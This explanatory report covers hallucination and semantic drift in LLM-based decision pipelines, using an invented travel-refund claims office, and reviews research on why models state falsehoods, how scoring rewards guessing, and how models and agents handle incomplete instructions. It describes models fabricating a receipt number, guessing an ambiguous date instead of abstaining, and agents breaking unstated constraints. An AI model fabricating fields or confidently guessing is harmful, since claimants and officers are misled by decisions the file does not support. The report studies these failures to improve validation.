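# Hallucination and semantic drift in LLM-based decision pipelines: what validation layers can and cannot guarantee

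## What are hallucination, semantic drift and validation in a decision pipeline?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Organisations now build LLMs into decision pipelines, which are sequences of model calls, ordinary software and people that turn an input, such as a letter or a medical file, into a decision or an action. Hallucination and semantic drift cause particular trouble in these pipelines. Hallucination is plausible output that is false or that the model's source material does not support. Semantic drift is a change in the material's meaning as it passes from one step to the next. A validation layer is any check on a model's output before it is used, whether by software, another model or a person.

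### How a language model produces text

The unit of prediction is the token, a word or a piece of a word. The model takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and the computation starts again. So the probability of a whole output x₁ … xₙ, for a prompt c, is a product of many small steps:

P(x₁ … xₙ | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | c, x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

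The software may always pick the most probable token, or it may pick at random, with more probable tokens chosen more often. Random selection means the same letter can produce different outputs on two runs. Older text generators worked from an explicit plan of the content. Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024) point out in *Know When To Stop* that current models generate text token by token, with no structure set beforehand.

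The first stage of training fits these probabilities to a large body of text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compare the result to autocomplete: it should spell correctly, and it may still make up somebody's date of birth. (The causes lie partly in the statistics of training and partly in how developers score models.)

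Suppose a letter gives a date as 04/05/2026 and the model has to write it out in words. If we treat each date as one token, the model might assign a probability of 0.50 to "4 May" and 0.45 to "5 April" (these figures are invented). The software picks "4 May". The output text doesn't record the 0.45, so the date looks as certain as any other to the person or program that reads it next.

### Hallucination

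OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements that language models generate. In its example, a chatbot confidently gave three different titles for one researcher's doctoral dissertation, all of them wrong.

That definition fits a question with no source document attached. Much of the work in a decision pipeline does have a source document, which makes a second kind of failure possible. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang et al., 2023) separates factuality hallucination, where the output conflicts with the world or cannot be verified against it, from faithfulness hallucination, where the output departs from the user's instructions or the supplied text, or contradicts itself. Blaming the building of the Eiffel Tower for the extinction of the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed, is a factuality hallucination.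 If the supplied text says the Nile rises in the Great Lakes region and the model's summary says it rises in the mountains, that is a faithfulness hallucination. A more recent survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), keeps the same division.

A model's output can be factually correct and still contradict its source text. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply counts as a hallucination only if the user meant the passage, rather than the real world, as the reference.

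Under Liu and colleagues' definition of hallucination, someone has to name a reference (a document, a database or the real world) and a rule for which source takes precedence when sources conflict. An evaluator then splits the output into single claims and judges each one true, false or unknown against the reference. The output counts as a hallucination if at least one claim is false. An office that uses a model faces the same choice. If a letter and an outside directory disagree about a clinic's address, someone must already have decided which one the model should follow.

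That definition does not count "unknown" as a hallucination. Earlier work on summarisation was stricter and treated any passage without support in the source as a hallucination, even if it was true. The stricter view seems better for decisions, because a receipt number with no basis in the file can get a claim paid whether or not the receipt exists. In a decision pipeline, hallucination is therefore best defined as a plausible, confidently stated output that is false or unsupported by the material the model received.

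### Semantic drift

"Semantic drift" is a messier term. Spataru and colleagues note that writers have used it with various meanings, and they define it fairly narrowly as a single generated text moving away from the subject of its prompt and getting steadily worse in relevance, coherence or truthfulness as it grows longer. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for changes in meaning that build up in the notes a model keeps and repeatedly summarises. In its example, a user says "I like mild spicy food". The notes come to record that the user likes spicy food, then that the user loves very spicy food, and the system ends up suggesting ghost pepper wings.

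Both can occur in a pipeline, so it is useful to define semantic drift broadly, as a change in the meaning of facts, instructions or constraints while a model generates a text, summarises it or passes it on.

Sources disagree on whether semantic drift is a type of hallucination. Spataru and colleagues cite a survey that classifies it as a sub-type, while Lam and colleagues list the two separately. They do overlap, since a summary that turns "mild" into "very" is also unfaithful to its source. The case for separating them rests mainly on omissions. In an example from *JUDGEBERT* (2025), a study of simplified legal text, the original clause specifies a maximum coverage amount and the simplified one doesn't. Every sentence in the simplified clause can be correct, and the reader will still believe that the cover has no limit. An omission "leaves no text to point at", as Fox, Markham and colleagues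 write in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), so a checker who looks for support in the original for each simplified sentence will find it every time and not notice that the limit is gone.

Drift takes other forms besides the dropped limit:

- A guess hardens into a fact. Fox and colleagues describe a consultation in which "I think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis in the notes. Clinicians wrote those notes, so the habit is not peculiar to machines.
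- A permission widens. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) reports summaries, written by one model run for the next, that restated an approval to delete one record as if it covered others.
- Degrees of obligation blur. When a model turns policy documents into rules for software, according to *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), the differences between "may", "should" and "shall" can disappear.
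- A long chain of reasoning loses touch with its task. *Answer Engineering* (2026), which deals with decisions that must follow a fixed protocol, lists omitted constraints, forgotten case details and reinterpreted variables.

### One claim in an invented claims office

A hypothetical office refunds the cost of travel to medical appointments. It handles 10,000 claims a year; this and all its other figures are invented. For each claim, a language model extracts fields such as the date and fare from the letters, summarises the evidence, compares it with the office's policy, and recommends paying the claim, refusing it, or referring it to an officer. Before any check, 500 of the 10,000 recommendations are wrong, meaning that a careful officer with the whole file would have recommended something else.

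One of the 500 is a letter the office receives on 20 July 2026 from a woman who took a £46 taxi home from hospital. Her clinic has also written a letter. The policy pays for a taxi if the claim arrives within 90 days of the journey, a receipt shows the fare, and a clinic confirms that the taxi was needed.

| What the file contains | What the model writes | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| No receipt and no mention of one | Receipt number: 48213 | Hallucinated field |
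| "I travelled on 04/05/2026" | Date of journey: 4 May 2026 | Guess at an ambiguous date |
| "She needs a taxi home on days when we sedate her" | "The clinic confirms that she needs a taxi home" | Lost condition |

The receipt number is a plain faithfulness hallucination. The form had a box for a number and the model filled it.

The date is a different sort of fault, because the letter supports 4 May just as well as 5 April. Such an input is underspecified, meaning that it lacks information needed to determine the right output or allows several readings. The choice matters because 4 May puts the claim 77 days after the journey, while 5 April puts it 106 days after, past the limit. The model may have guessed right, but it was wrong to choose a date when nothing in the input favoured one over the other.

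The clinic's sentence has drifted because the summary dropped its condition. Someone reading only the summary wouldn't suspect that the original had one, and the file doesn't record whether the clinic sedated her that day.

The model then compares the claim with the policy without error. The claim appears to be in time and to have a receipt and the clinic's confirmation, so the model recommends that the office pay £46. It should have recommended referral, and the officer would then have written to ask about the receipt, the date and the sedation. The answers might all favour the claimant, but the recommendation is still wrong because the file does not establish any of them.

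iunera, a software vendor, gives a similar illustration on its blog. Scanning software reads a receipt as milk at 4.50, and a language model returns the milk and the price together with a category, "Dairy", and a quantity of 2. The result passes the format check. The vendor calls this semantic drift, though the two added values are really hallucinations; usage is loose enough that one has to look at the example rather than the label.

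### The checks that a case meets

Some checks need a specification, which is an exact statement of the property to test. Others rest on a score or on somebody's judgment. A pipeline that used every common kind might apply them to the taxi claim in roughly this order:

1. A schema check tests form: the required fields exist, the date is a date, the fare is a number. The invented receipt number passes.
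2. Rule checks test values against limits and against each other. Software counts 77 days from 4 May, which is under 90, and passes the claim.
3. A logical proof tests whether the recommendation follows from a formal version of the policy. From the facts as the model recorded them, "pay" does follow.
4. A statistical threshold stops outputs whose uncertainty score is too high. If the score picks up the near-tie between the two dates, the claim may stop here.
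5. A judge model, meaning a language model that assesses a model's output, compares the record with the letters. It could notice the missing receipt. The missing condition is harder.
6. A human reviewer reads the claim, or reads only the claims that earlier checks have flagged.
7. A fallback takes over when a check fails or the model declines to answer. The office might write to the claimant, pass the file to an officer, or hold the payment as a safe default.

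Real pipelines leave some of these out or change the order. iunera sketches a shorter version that follows the same pattern of structure, then consistency of meaning, then recovery. Putting cheap software checks before expensive human ones is mostly common sense.

The taxi claim passes the first three checks because they work on the record, and the faults arose when the model wrote it. *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (2026) draws a related contrast between checks on declared rules, which catch only the violations somebody thought to declare, and evaluations of meaning, which can miss a break further upstream when the output still looks plausible.

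### Three things that people call a guarantee

A deterministic guarantee is a property that holds for every output that passes a check, provided that the check and its inputs are correct. If software blocks every payment above £200, then no payment that passes exceeds £200. The guarantee covers only that property. A rule that receipt numbers must have five digits gives an equally solid guarantee, but 48213 satisfies it whether or not a receipt with that number exists.

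A statistical guarantee is a bound on how often errors occur over many cases, under stated assumptions. The office might have grounds to say that at most 2% of the claims it pays without review are wrong, as long as new claims resemble those used to set the threshold. On 5,000 such payments, that bound allows up to 100 errors on average. It does not identify which payments are wrong or guarantee a correct decision for the woman with the taxi fare.

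A validation layer may also show a measured improvement with no bound. Suppose the office tries a judge model on 1,000 old claims and wrong recommendations fall from 50 to 30. This is evidence, perhaps good evidence, that the judge model helps, but a clinic could change the layout of its letters next month and undo the gain. The count becomes a statistical guarantee only after somebody states how the sample relates to future claims and derives a bound from it. Liu and colleagues raise a more basic concern about claims such as "reduces hallucinations by 40%": without a stated reference for what is true, it is unclear what the 40% measures.

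### Counting the mistakes of a check

A check can fail by passing a wrong output (a false accept), as the schema stage did with the taxi claim, or by stopping a right one (a false reject). Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Tokens to Semantics* that missed fabrications can harm users and institutions, while false alarms use up limited capacity for human review. False rejects add up quickly when most outputs are right. The invented office produces 9,500 correct recommendations a year, and a check that stopped one in twenty of them would send 475 sound cases to an officer, nearly as many as the 500 errors it is meant to catch.

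Abstention means declining to answer, or asking for more information, instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. None abstained, and each gave a different, specific and wrong expansion. In the claims office, referring a claim or writing back to the claimant because the date is unclear counts as abstention.

The answer rate is the share of cases in which the system answers instead of abstaining. If the office's model abstained on 1,000 of its 10,000 claims, the answer rate would be 90%. An error rate means little without the answer rate, because a system can lower its error rate to almost any level by abstaining on nearly every case.

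Residual risk is the total harm done by errors that remain after all the checks and fallbacks. It is the sum R = n₁h₁ + n₂h₂ + …, where, for each kind of error, n is the number that get through and h is the harm each one does. The harm per error can matter more than the number of errors. Fifty bus fares of £4 paid by mistake cost the office £200, whereas a single wrong refusal might lead a patient who cannot afford the taxi to miss the next appointment.

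## Why do language models state falsehoods, and must they?

Kalai and colleagues argue that a language model would state falsehoods even if every sentence in its training data were true (preprint, September 2025; *Nature*, April 2026). They trace the falsehoods to two causes. First, some facts have no pattern for a model to learn during pretraining, the first stage of training. Second, developers then refine the model and choose between versions by their test scores, and most tests give more credit to a lucky guess than to "I don't know".

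### Writing is at least as hard as judging

In their argument about pretraining, Kalai and colleagues compare generating text with a yes-or-no task called Is-It-Valid, in which a classifier labels a piece of text as valid or an error. They show how to turn any language model into such a classifier, and prove that a pretrained model that classifies badly must also generate errors. Statisticians already know a good deal about why classifiers fail, and that knowledge therefore applies to hallucination too.

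Each text in a finite set of plausible texts is either valid (in V) or an error (in E). The training data follow a probability distribution p that gives errors zero probability. The trained model is a second distribution, p̂, and its error rate, err, is the probability that it generates a text in E.

Half the items in the Is-It-Valid test come from p, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. To classify a text, look up the probability that the model gives it. If that exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, label the text valid; otherwise label it an error. Theorem 1 then states:

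err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err_iiv is the share of test items that the classifier labels wrongly.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ measures miscalibration. Take all the texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, and add up their probability under the model and again under p. δ is the gap between the two totals.

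As a hypothetical example, if the classifier mislabels 10% of items, |V|/|E| is 0.5% and δ is 1%, the model must err at least 18.5% of the time.

The factor of 2 follows from considering the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. An error that it wrongly accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model must give that error a probability above 1/|E| for the classifier to accept it, so the model generates it more than twice as often as it appears in the test. A valid text that the classifier wrongly rejects makes up a share of the test equal to half the text's probability under p. A well-calibrated model gives the low-probability texts that the classifier rejects about the same total probability as p does. The valid texts among them can account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, so the rest must fall on errors.

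The theorem holds for any model, but it is therefore informative only when δ is small, meaning the model is close to calibrated. Pretraining tends to make δ small. If δ were well above zero, scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down by a constant would improve the model's fit to its training data, so training that optimises the fit will reduce δ. Later training can increase it again. OpenAI's version of the preprint reproduces charts showing that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its actual success rate much better before reinforcement learning than after it.

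### Facts that appear once

A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling has regularities, but knowing a million birthdays doesn't help it predict the next one. For facts like birthdays, Kalai and colleagues derive a more concrete lower bound on a pretrained model's hallucination rate, which is roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, the model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays.

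The model need not get the once-only birthdays wrong, because it could memorise them. They matter because they indicate how many birthdays are missing from the training data, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species she has seen only once, then about a fifth of her next sightings will be of species new to her. In the same way, about a fifth of the birthdays that people mention or ask about will be missing from the training data. The model's guess about such a date cannot depend on the real date, so it is no more likely to be right than if someone had picked the real date at random after training ended.

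The full bound subtracts some corrections. For birthdays, where each person has 364 wrong dates, it says that with 99% probability

err ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of once-only facts and N is the number of training examples. With s at 20% and N at 100 million (both for illustration), the corrections before δ come to about 2 percentage points, and the floor is 18%. With only a million examples the floor falls to about 8%, so the round figure of 20% assumes a very large training set.

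Kalai and colleagues also prove that this lower bound on the error rate is about as high as it could be. They describe a model that memorises every birthday it has seen. For other birthdays, it abstains exactly as often as the training text does and otherwise picks a date at random. This model is perfectly calibrated, and its error rate is close to 20%. It could remove the errors by abstaining on every birthday it hadn't seen, but it would then say "I don't know" more often than the training text does, which pretraining discourages. Adding more abstentions to the training data does not solve the problem, because the bound already accounts for them.

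The idea goes back to a result that two of the four researchers first released in 2023. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) treats a simpler case with no prompts or abstentions. One of its examples is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday because it had good reviews. A model that predicts text well should treat such sentences as likely, since people often write them, but almost any particular one it makes up will be false. If half of such sentences appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model should hallucinate in about half of those it generates.

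Other errors have different causes. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, because it received the word as four tokens (D, EEP, SEE, K) rather than as separate letters. A reasoning model from the same company spelled the word out and counted one. OpenAI's preprint lists other causes: falsehoods in the training data, prompts unlike anything in it, and problems too hard for any computer to solve in practice. Kalai and Vempala's bound does not explain why models invent book and article references, since authors and publishers repeat real titles all over the web. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store all the titles.

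The bound also has little bearing on much of the work in a claims office. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must invent things about a document it has been given, because a check against the document could filter the inventions out. The invented receipt number 48213 is one such error. The rarity of a fact can't explain it, since avoiding the error only required detecting that the letter mentioned no receipt.

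### Why guessing survives later training

Developers have many methods for reducing hallucination after pretraining, and several work. Kalai and colleagues argue that the remaining errors persist because of how tests score an unsure model. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a model with any chance of being right scores higher on average by guessing than by abstaining. With a 10% chance, for example, it can expect 0.1 points from guessing and none from abstaining.

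Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs L points and abstaining scores 0. If the model's chance of being right is q, its expected score for answering is

q × 1 − (1 − q) × L

This is above zero exactly when q exceeds the answering threshold t = L/(1 + L). A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. Awarding t points for an abstention, with no penalty for errors, leads to the same choices.

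An office can set L from its own costs. If a correct date from the model saves £5 of an officer's time and a wrong one costs £45 to put right (again, invented figures), then L is 9, and the model should fill in a date only if that date has more than a 90% chance of being correct. The model gave "4 May" a probability of 0.50, so it should have referred the claim. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the same model scores best by writing "4 May". The rule needs a believable value for q, and a model's own probability may be badly wrong.

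Results from two OpenAI models show how much the scoring matters. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the other 63.2%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made more than three times as many errors. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that only correct answers would count and that they should make their best guess, GPT-5-mini stopped abstaining and answered 21.8% correctly, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%. Its earlier, lower score therefore reflected caution rather than a lack of knowledge.

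Most well-known tests give no credit for answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found this in nine of the ten tests they examined from popular rankings, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to score replies from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains hallucinations, while an abstention might get 3 or 4 for being unhelpful.

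They propose printing the scoring rule next to the question, which they call an open rubric. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. A closed rubric leaves the rule out, so no single model can be best for every penalty unless it is always right. They concede that closed rubrics have one advantage, since real users rarely state a confidence threshold.

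### What happened on SimpleQA

To test whether scoring could discourage a useful safeguard, Kalai and colleagues ran four frontier models on SimpleQA in February 2026. With the safeguard, a model answered each question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. The table shows the results when the question did not mention scoring. The published scores use penalties of 0 and 1 for wrong answers, and subtracting the second score from the first gives the share of wrong answers to within about a percentage point.

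| Model | Correct, no safeguard | Wrong | No answer | Correct, with safeguard | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The safeguard cut wrong answers by about two-thirds for three of the four models and by a third for Claude Opus 4.5, which had already been abstaining on a third of the questions. It also reduced every model's correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But when each error lost a point, the safeguard raised all four models' scores, with GPT-5's rising from 0.05 to 0.28.

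With the scoring rule printed in the prompt, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty tested. At a penalty of 1, Gemini 3 Pro rose from 0.46 to 0.55 and GPT-5 from 0.18 to 0.30. At a penalty of 0, the gains were only 0.01 to 0.02, and they came from a different procedure. Because abstaining makes no sense when errors aren't penalised, the model instead picked the better of its two answers. This somewhat weakens the claim that open rubrics favour the safeguard even on plain accuracy.

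The results at high penalties matter more for anyone who hopes to control a model by telling it the penalty for wrong answers. At penalties of 3 and 9, with the rule stated, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard. A program that replied "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have scored higher. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right, although the prompt had told the model to answer only if it was more than 75% confident. Kalai and colleagues found that the models abstained more as the threshold rose in all cases but one, but not nearly enough.

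The safeguard doesn't fully fix this either, because a model can give the same wrong answer twice. Going by the table, Claude Opus 4.5 with the safeguard would score about −0.26 at a penalty of 3.

Kalai and colleagues ran the four models at default settings and used another language model, GPT-4.1, as the grader, so this was not a controlled comparison. There is also some doubt about one model, because the notes released with the code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, list GPT-5.2 where the article lists GPT-5.

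The larger claim, that accuracy rankings have caused hallucination to persist, is plausible but less well supported. The experiment shows that a developer optimizing for accuracy would have a reason to turn down this safeguard. It did not involve training models under different scoring rules, which would test the claim directly.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

Kalai and Vempala's paper and the *Nature* article both reject the claim that all language models must hallucinate. Kalai and Vempala warn against it in their introduction, and OpenAI's own summary lists inevitability among the misconceptions because a model can abstain. People have often drawn the claim from the title of Kalai and Vempala's paper, which says that calibrated models "must" hallucinate. Live in the Future, a website, described the *Nature* article as explaining why a high hallucination rate was "structurally inevitable".

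There is a separate argument for inevitability from the theory of computation, which Xu and colleagues published in 2024. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, restate it in a slightly stronger form. It relies only on the fact that a language model is a computer program, so no architecture or training set escapes it. In outline:

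1. Put all possible language models in a numbered list, and all possible inputs in another. Both lists are infinite.
2. Define the truth so that the acceptable answers to input number n exclude whatever the first n models would output for it. Some acceptable answer always remains, because there are infinitely many possible texts.
3. Model number 7 is then wrong on input 7, input 8 and every later input. The same goes for any other model from its own number onwards.

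The proof is sound, but its "truth" is artificial, constructed to contradict every model in turn. The proof gives no reason to think that journey dates or clinic addresses follow such a pattern. It also counts inputs without weighting them by how often they occur.

Suzuki and colleagues reply that an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny total probability. There are infinitely many possible letters of more than a million pages, for example, but no office will ever receive one. They prove that, with a suitable algorithm and enough good training data, the probability of a hallucination can be made as close to zero as one likes if the designer knows something about how long inputs tend to be. Both theorems can be true of the same model, because it may fail on infinitely many inputs but almost never receive any of them.

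Much depends on what counts as "enough good training data." Suzuki and colleagues assume nothing about how answers relate to questions, so sufficient data would seem to need nearly every question that is likely to come up. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many natural collections, a constant share of items appears exactly once however large the collection grows. If facts behave like that, more data would leave the share of unseen facts roughly unchanged. The practical disagreement is therefore about how quickly rare facts run out, which neither theorem settles.

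Abstention is a more direct way to avoid hallucination. OpenAI's preprint describes a system that contains a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is right, the system never hallucinates, but it is not much use for reading letters. The preprint cites theoretical work by Kalavasis and colleagues and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data will either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. A model can therefore avoid hallucination by giving fewer answers. GPT-5-mini's results on SimpleQA give some idea of the trade-off, as it left 63% of the questions unanswered and still got 21% wrong.

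None of this gives an error rate for a particular pipeline. Kalai and colleagues' bound applies to models that remain close to calibrated, and the further-trained models that offices normally use may not be. Xu and colleagues' theorem doesn't give the frequency of errors, and Suzuki and colleagues' theorem guarantees a low rate under conditions that an office can't verify. The database example doesn't specify how many claims would fall outside the database, and the invented office's count of 500 wrong recommendations is an assumption. A real office would need officers to rework a sample of its own claims and count the wrong recommendations.

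### Measured rates in 2026

Published hallucination rates for 2026 vary widely, partly because evaluators use different denominators. In Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA runs, the four models answered between 28% and 47% of all questions incorrectly when the prompt didn't mention scoring. Artificial Analysis, a company, runs another test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. According to Live in the Future, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, answered 57% of the questions on that test correctly, the highest score at the time, and had a hallucination rate of nearly 90%.

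Those two figures can't both be shares of all the questions. The hallucination rate only makes sense as a share of the 43% of questions that GPT-5.5 failed to answer correctly. On nearly nine in ten of those, it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. It therefore gave wrong answers to a little under 40% of all questions, which is in the same range as the SimpleQA results.

The choice of denominator can even reverse a ranking. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest share of wrong answers on SimpleQA, at 28% of all questions. But of the questions it didn't get right, it answered about 97% wrongly because it almost never abstained, compared with about 48% for Claude Opus 4.5. An office that refers doubtful claims to an officer should consider both numbers, since the first indicates how many errors to expect and the second how often the model will abstain when it doesn't have the right answer. Both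 tests ask for facts from memory, though, and a model that reads a claimant's letter performs a different task.

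## What do models do with ambiguous or incomplete input?

When a claimant's letter doesn't contain the answer that the form requires, models often guess, as the model did with the date 04/05/2026. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, models guessed even when they could have asked. Scoring that rewards lucky guesses is one likely reason. How often models guess depends on the model, the software around it, and the kind of information that is missing.

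### Several readings, missing facts and contradictions

The taxi claim contains a date that can be read two ways, and it lacks a needed fact, whether the clinic sedated the woman that day. An input can also contradict itself. For example, her letter might date the journey 4 May while the clinic's letter dates the appointment 6 May.

Better knowledge of the world can't settle the date or the sedation. Suppose 55% of claimants who write 04/05 mean 4 May (an invented figure). Even a model trained on complete data about how people write dates could do no better than guess 4 May and be right 55% of the time, because only the claimant knows which date she meant. A calendar doesn't help much either. In England, 5 April 2026 was Easter Sunday and 4 May was a bank holiday, but hospitals treat people on both.

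Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, put the same point in a formula. Let C be the conversation so far, I what the user wants, and R the model's response. Then

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C)

where the sum runs over everything the user might want. A more capable model can improve P(R | I), which describes how well it carries out a known request. P(I | C) describes how well it can tell what the request is, and that depends on what the conversation contains. If the office holds an appointment register, looking up the woman's visit would settle the date. Otherwise the right output is a question to her or a referral to an officer.

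Contradictions are a little different because a rule can sometimes settle them. The office may have decided that the clinic's dates take precedence over the claimant's, and ordinary software can detect that two dates differ. Without such a rule, somebody has to ask. There is less evidence on how models handle contradictions. For example, *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explicitly leaves conflicting information out of its tests of agents.

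### Instructions that arrive in pieces

People often explain what they want a bit at a time. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tests how models handle this by splitting complete instructions from existing tests into pieces that together carry the same information. One instruction was a math problem about a boy who makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 every 15 minutes to melting, and wants 60. The first piece contained only the question of how long he would need to get ready for the snowball fight. Four more pieces gave his opponent, the rate at which he makes snowballs, his target and the melting rate.

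Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It revealed at most one piece per turn, choosing whichever fitted the conversation. An automatic grader marked each full answer the tested model attempted, and the conversation ended when an answer was right or the pieces ran out. The tested model could ask questions, but nobody told it that the instruction was incomplete.

Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 of these conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and solving sums. Average performance was 90% when a model received the whole instruction at once and 65% when it received the pieces. The drop appeared even in conversations of two turns. (They also print the average drop as 39% and as 35%, neither of which follows from 90 and 65, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.)

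Laban and colleagues divide the loss in performance when an instruction arrives in pieces over a conversation into two parts. Aptitude is how well a model does in its best runs, and unreliability is the gap between its best and worst runs. In an invented example, a model scores 95 at best and 85 at worst when it receives the whole instruction at once, and 90 at best and 40 at worst when it receives the pieces. Its aptitude falls by 5 points, while its unreliability grows from 10 points to 50. The researchers found a minor loss of aptitude and a large rise in unreliability, even in the strongest models. An office that tries such a conversation once and likes the result therefore has little evidence about how the next one will go.

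They trace the failures to models writing long replies, proposing complete solutions too early, filling gaps with wrong assumptions, and then relying too heavily on their own earlier answers. The simulation was easier than real life in one respect, because the user always had all the necessary information and eventually provided it.

### A dispute about the cause

Liu and colleagues replied in February 2026 that the models had not lost any ability. They see an early guess as a sensible response to training that rewards helpfulness and penalises evasive answers. They attribute the problem to a mismatch between what a user means and how the model interprets it, and argue that the simulated user made this worse by never correcting a wrong assumption. It only gave the next piece of the instruction, which the model could easily treat as agreement.

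Their remedy puts a mediator model between the user and the assistant. The mediator rewrites the conversation as one complete request, which the assistant then answers. Another model wrote the mediator's rules by comparing failed conversations with successful single-message versions of the same tasks, using five examples per task. One rule is to take figures and details only from the user's messages and ignore the assistant's.

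Liu and colleagues tested this on four of the six original tasks and revealed the pieces in a logical order. GPT-5.2 averaged 91% with whole instructions, 48.5% with pieces, and 72.6% when the mediator rewrote the pieces. (The 91% is the mean of its four task scores, which doesn't match the published average of 92.7%.) GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking also gained 20 to 21 points from rewriting. In all three models, rewriting recovered roughly three-fifths of the loss. Forgetting does not seem to be the main problem, because a memory system that stored and retrieved the user's facts raised GPT-4o-mini's score by only 3 points.

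The recovery is good evidence that the models could do the tasks. It is weaker evidence against Laban and colleagues, who had found only a minor loss of aptitude and had listed reliance on earlier answers among the causes. A rule to ignore the assistant's messages addresses that reliance. Liu and colleagues also tested the mediator on the same simulated user from which it had learned its rules, and real claimants are more varied.

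Liu and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that a bigger model can't recover details the user leaves out, because they are absent from the conversation. That is true of the taxi claim, but it fits their own experiment less well, where the user keeps supplying pieces until the task is solved or none are left. Rewriting worked in the experiment because the conversation contained the information. A mediator could gather the details of a claim from three separate letters, but it could not find out which date the claimant meant, and if told to write a complete request, it might well make one up.

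### Agents that act on incomplete instructions

An agent is a model that acts by running commands or calling other software. A harness is the program that passes on the agent's commands and returns the results. An agent that guesses wrong can delete a file or pay a claim before anyone reads the guess.

Pu and colleagues built 285 incomplete tasks from three existing collections, covering office work, software repair (SWE-Bench Pro) and the use of outside tools (MCP-Atlas). A model identified the details in each instruction and estimated how necessary each one was and how easily an agent could guess it. The researchers then deleted one or two details and ran agents on each incomplete task several times. The agents always failed some tasks without the missing detail and succeeded only sometimes on others. In a third group, they reliably worked the detail out for themselves, so agents do not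 always need to ask when input is incomplete.

The agents could ask a simulated user questions, but the user answered only about the deleted details. With full instructions, Claude Opus 4.5 solved every MCP-Atlas task at least once in three attempts. With details missing, it solved 47%, which rose to 78% when it could ask the user. GPT-5.2 solved 100%, 42% and 74% under the same three conditions.

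How often models asked questions varied widely by model and task. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 97% of its MCP-Atlas runs, while Gemini 3 Flash asked none on software repair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73% of its runs on MCP-Atlas and 11% on software repair.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) compared vague information with missing information. It used seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks, one complete and six with a vague or missing goal, context or constraint. Context is information such as which data source to use, and constraints are rules about what the agent may do. Each of five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the task and kept to the constraints in the complete version.

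| What the agent received | Finished | Kept to constraints | Succeeded | Estimated success if its questions got answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | n/a |
| Vague goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Vague context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Vague constraint | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
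| Missing constraint | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

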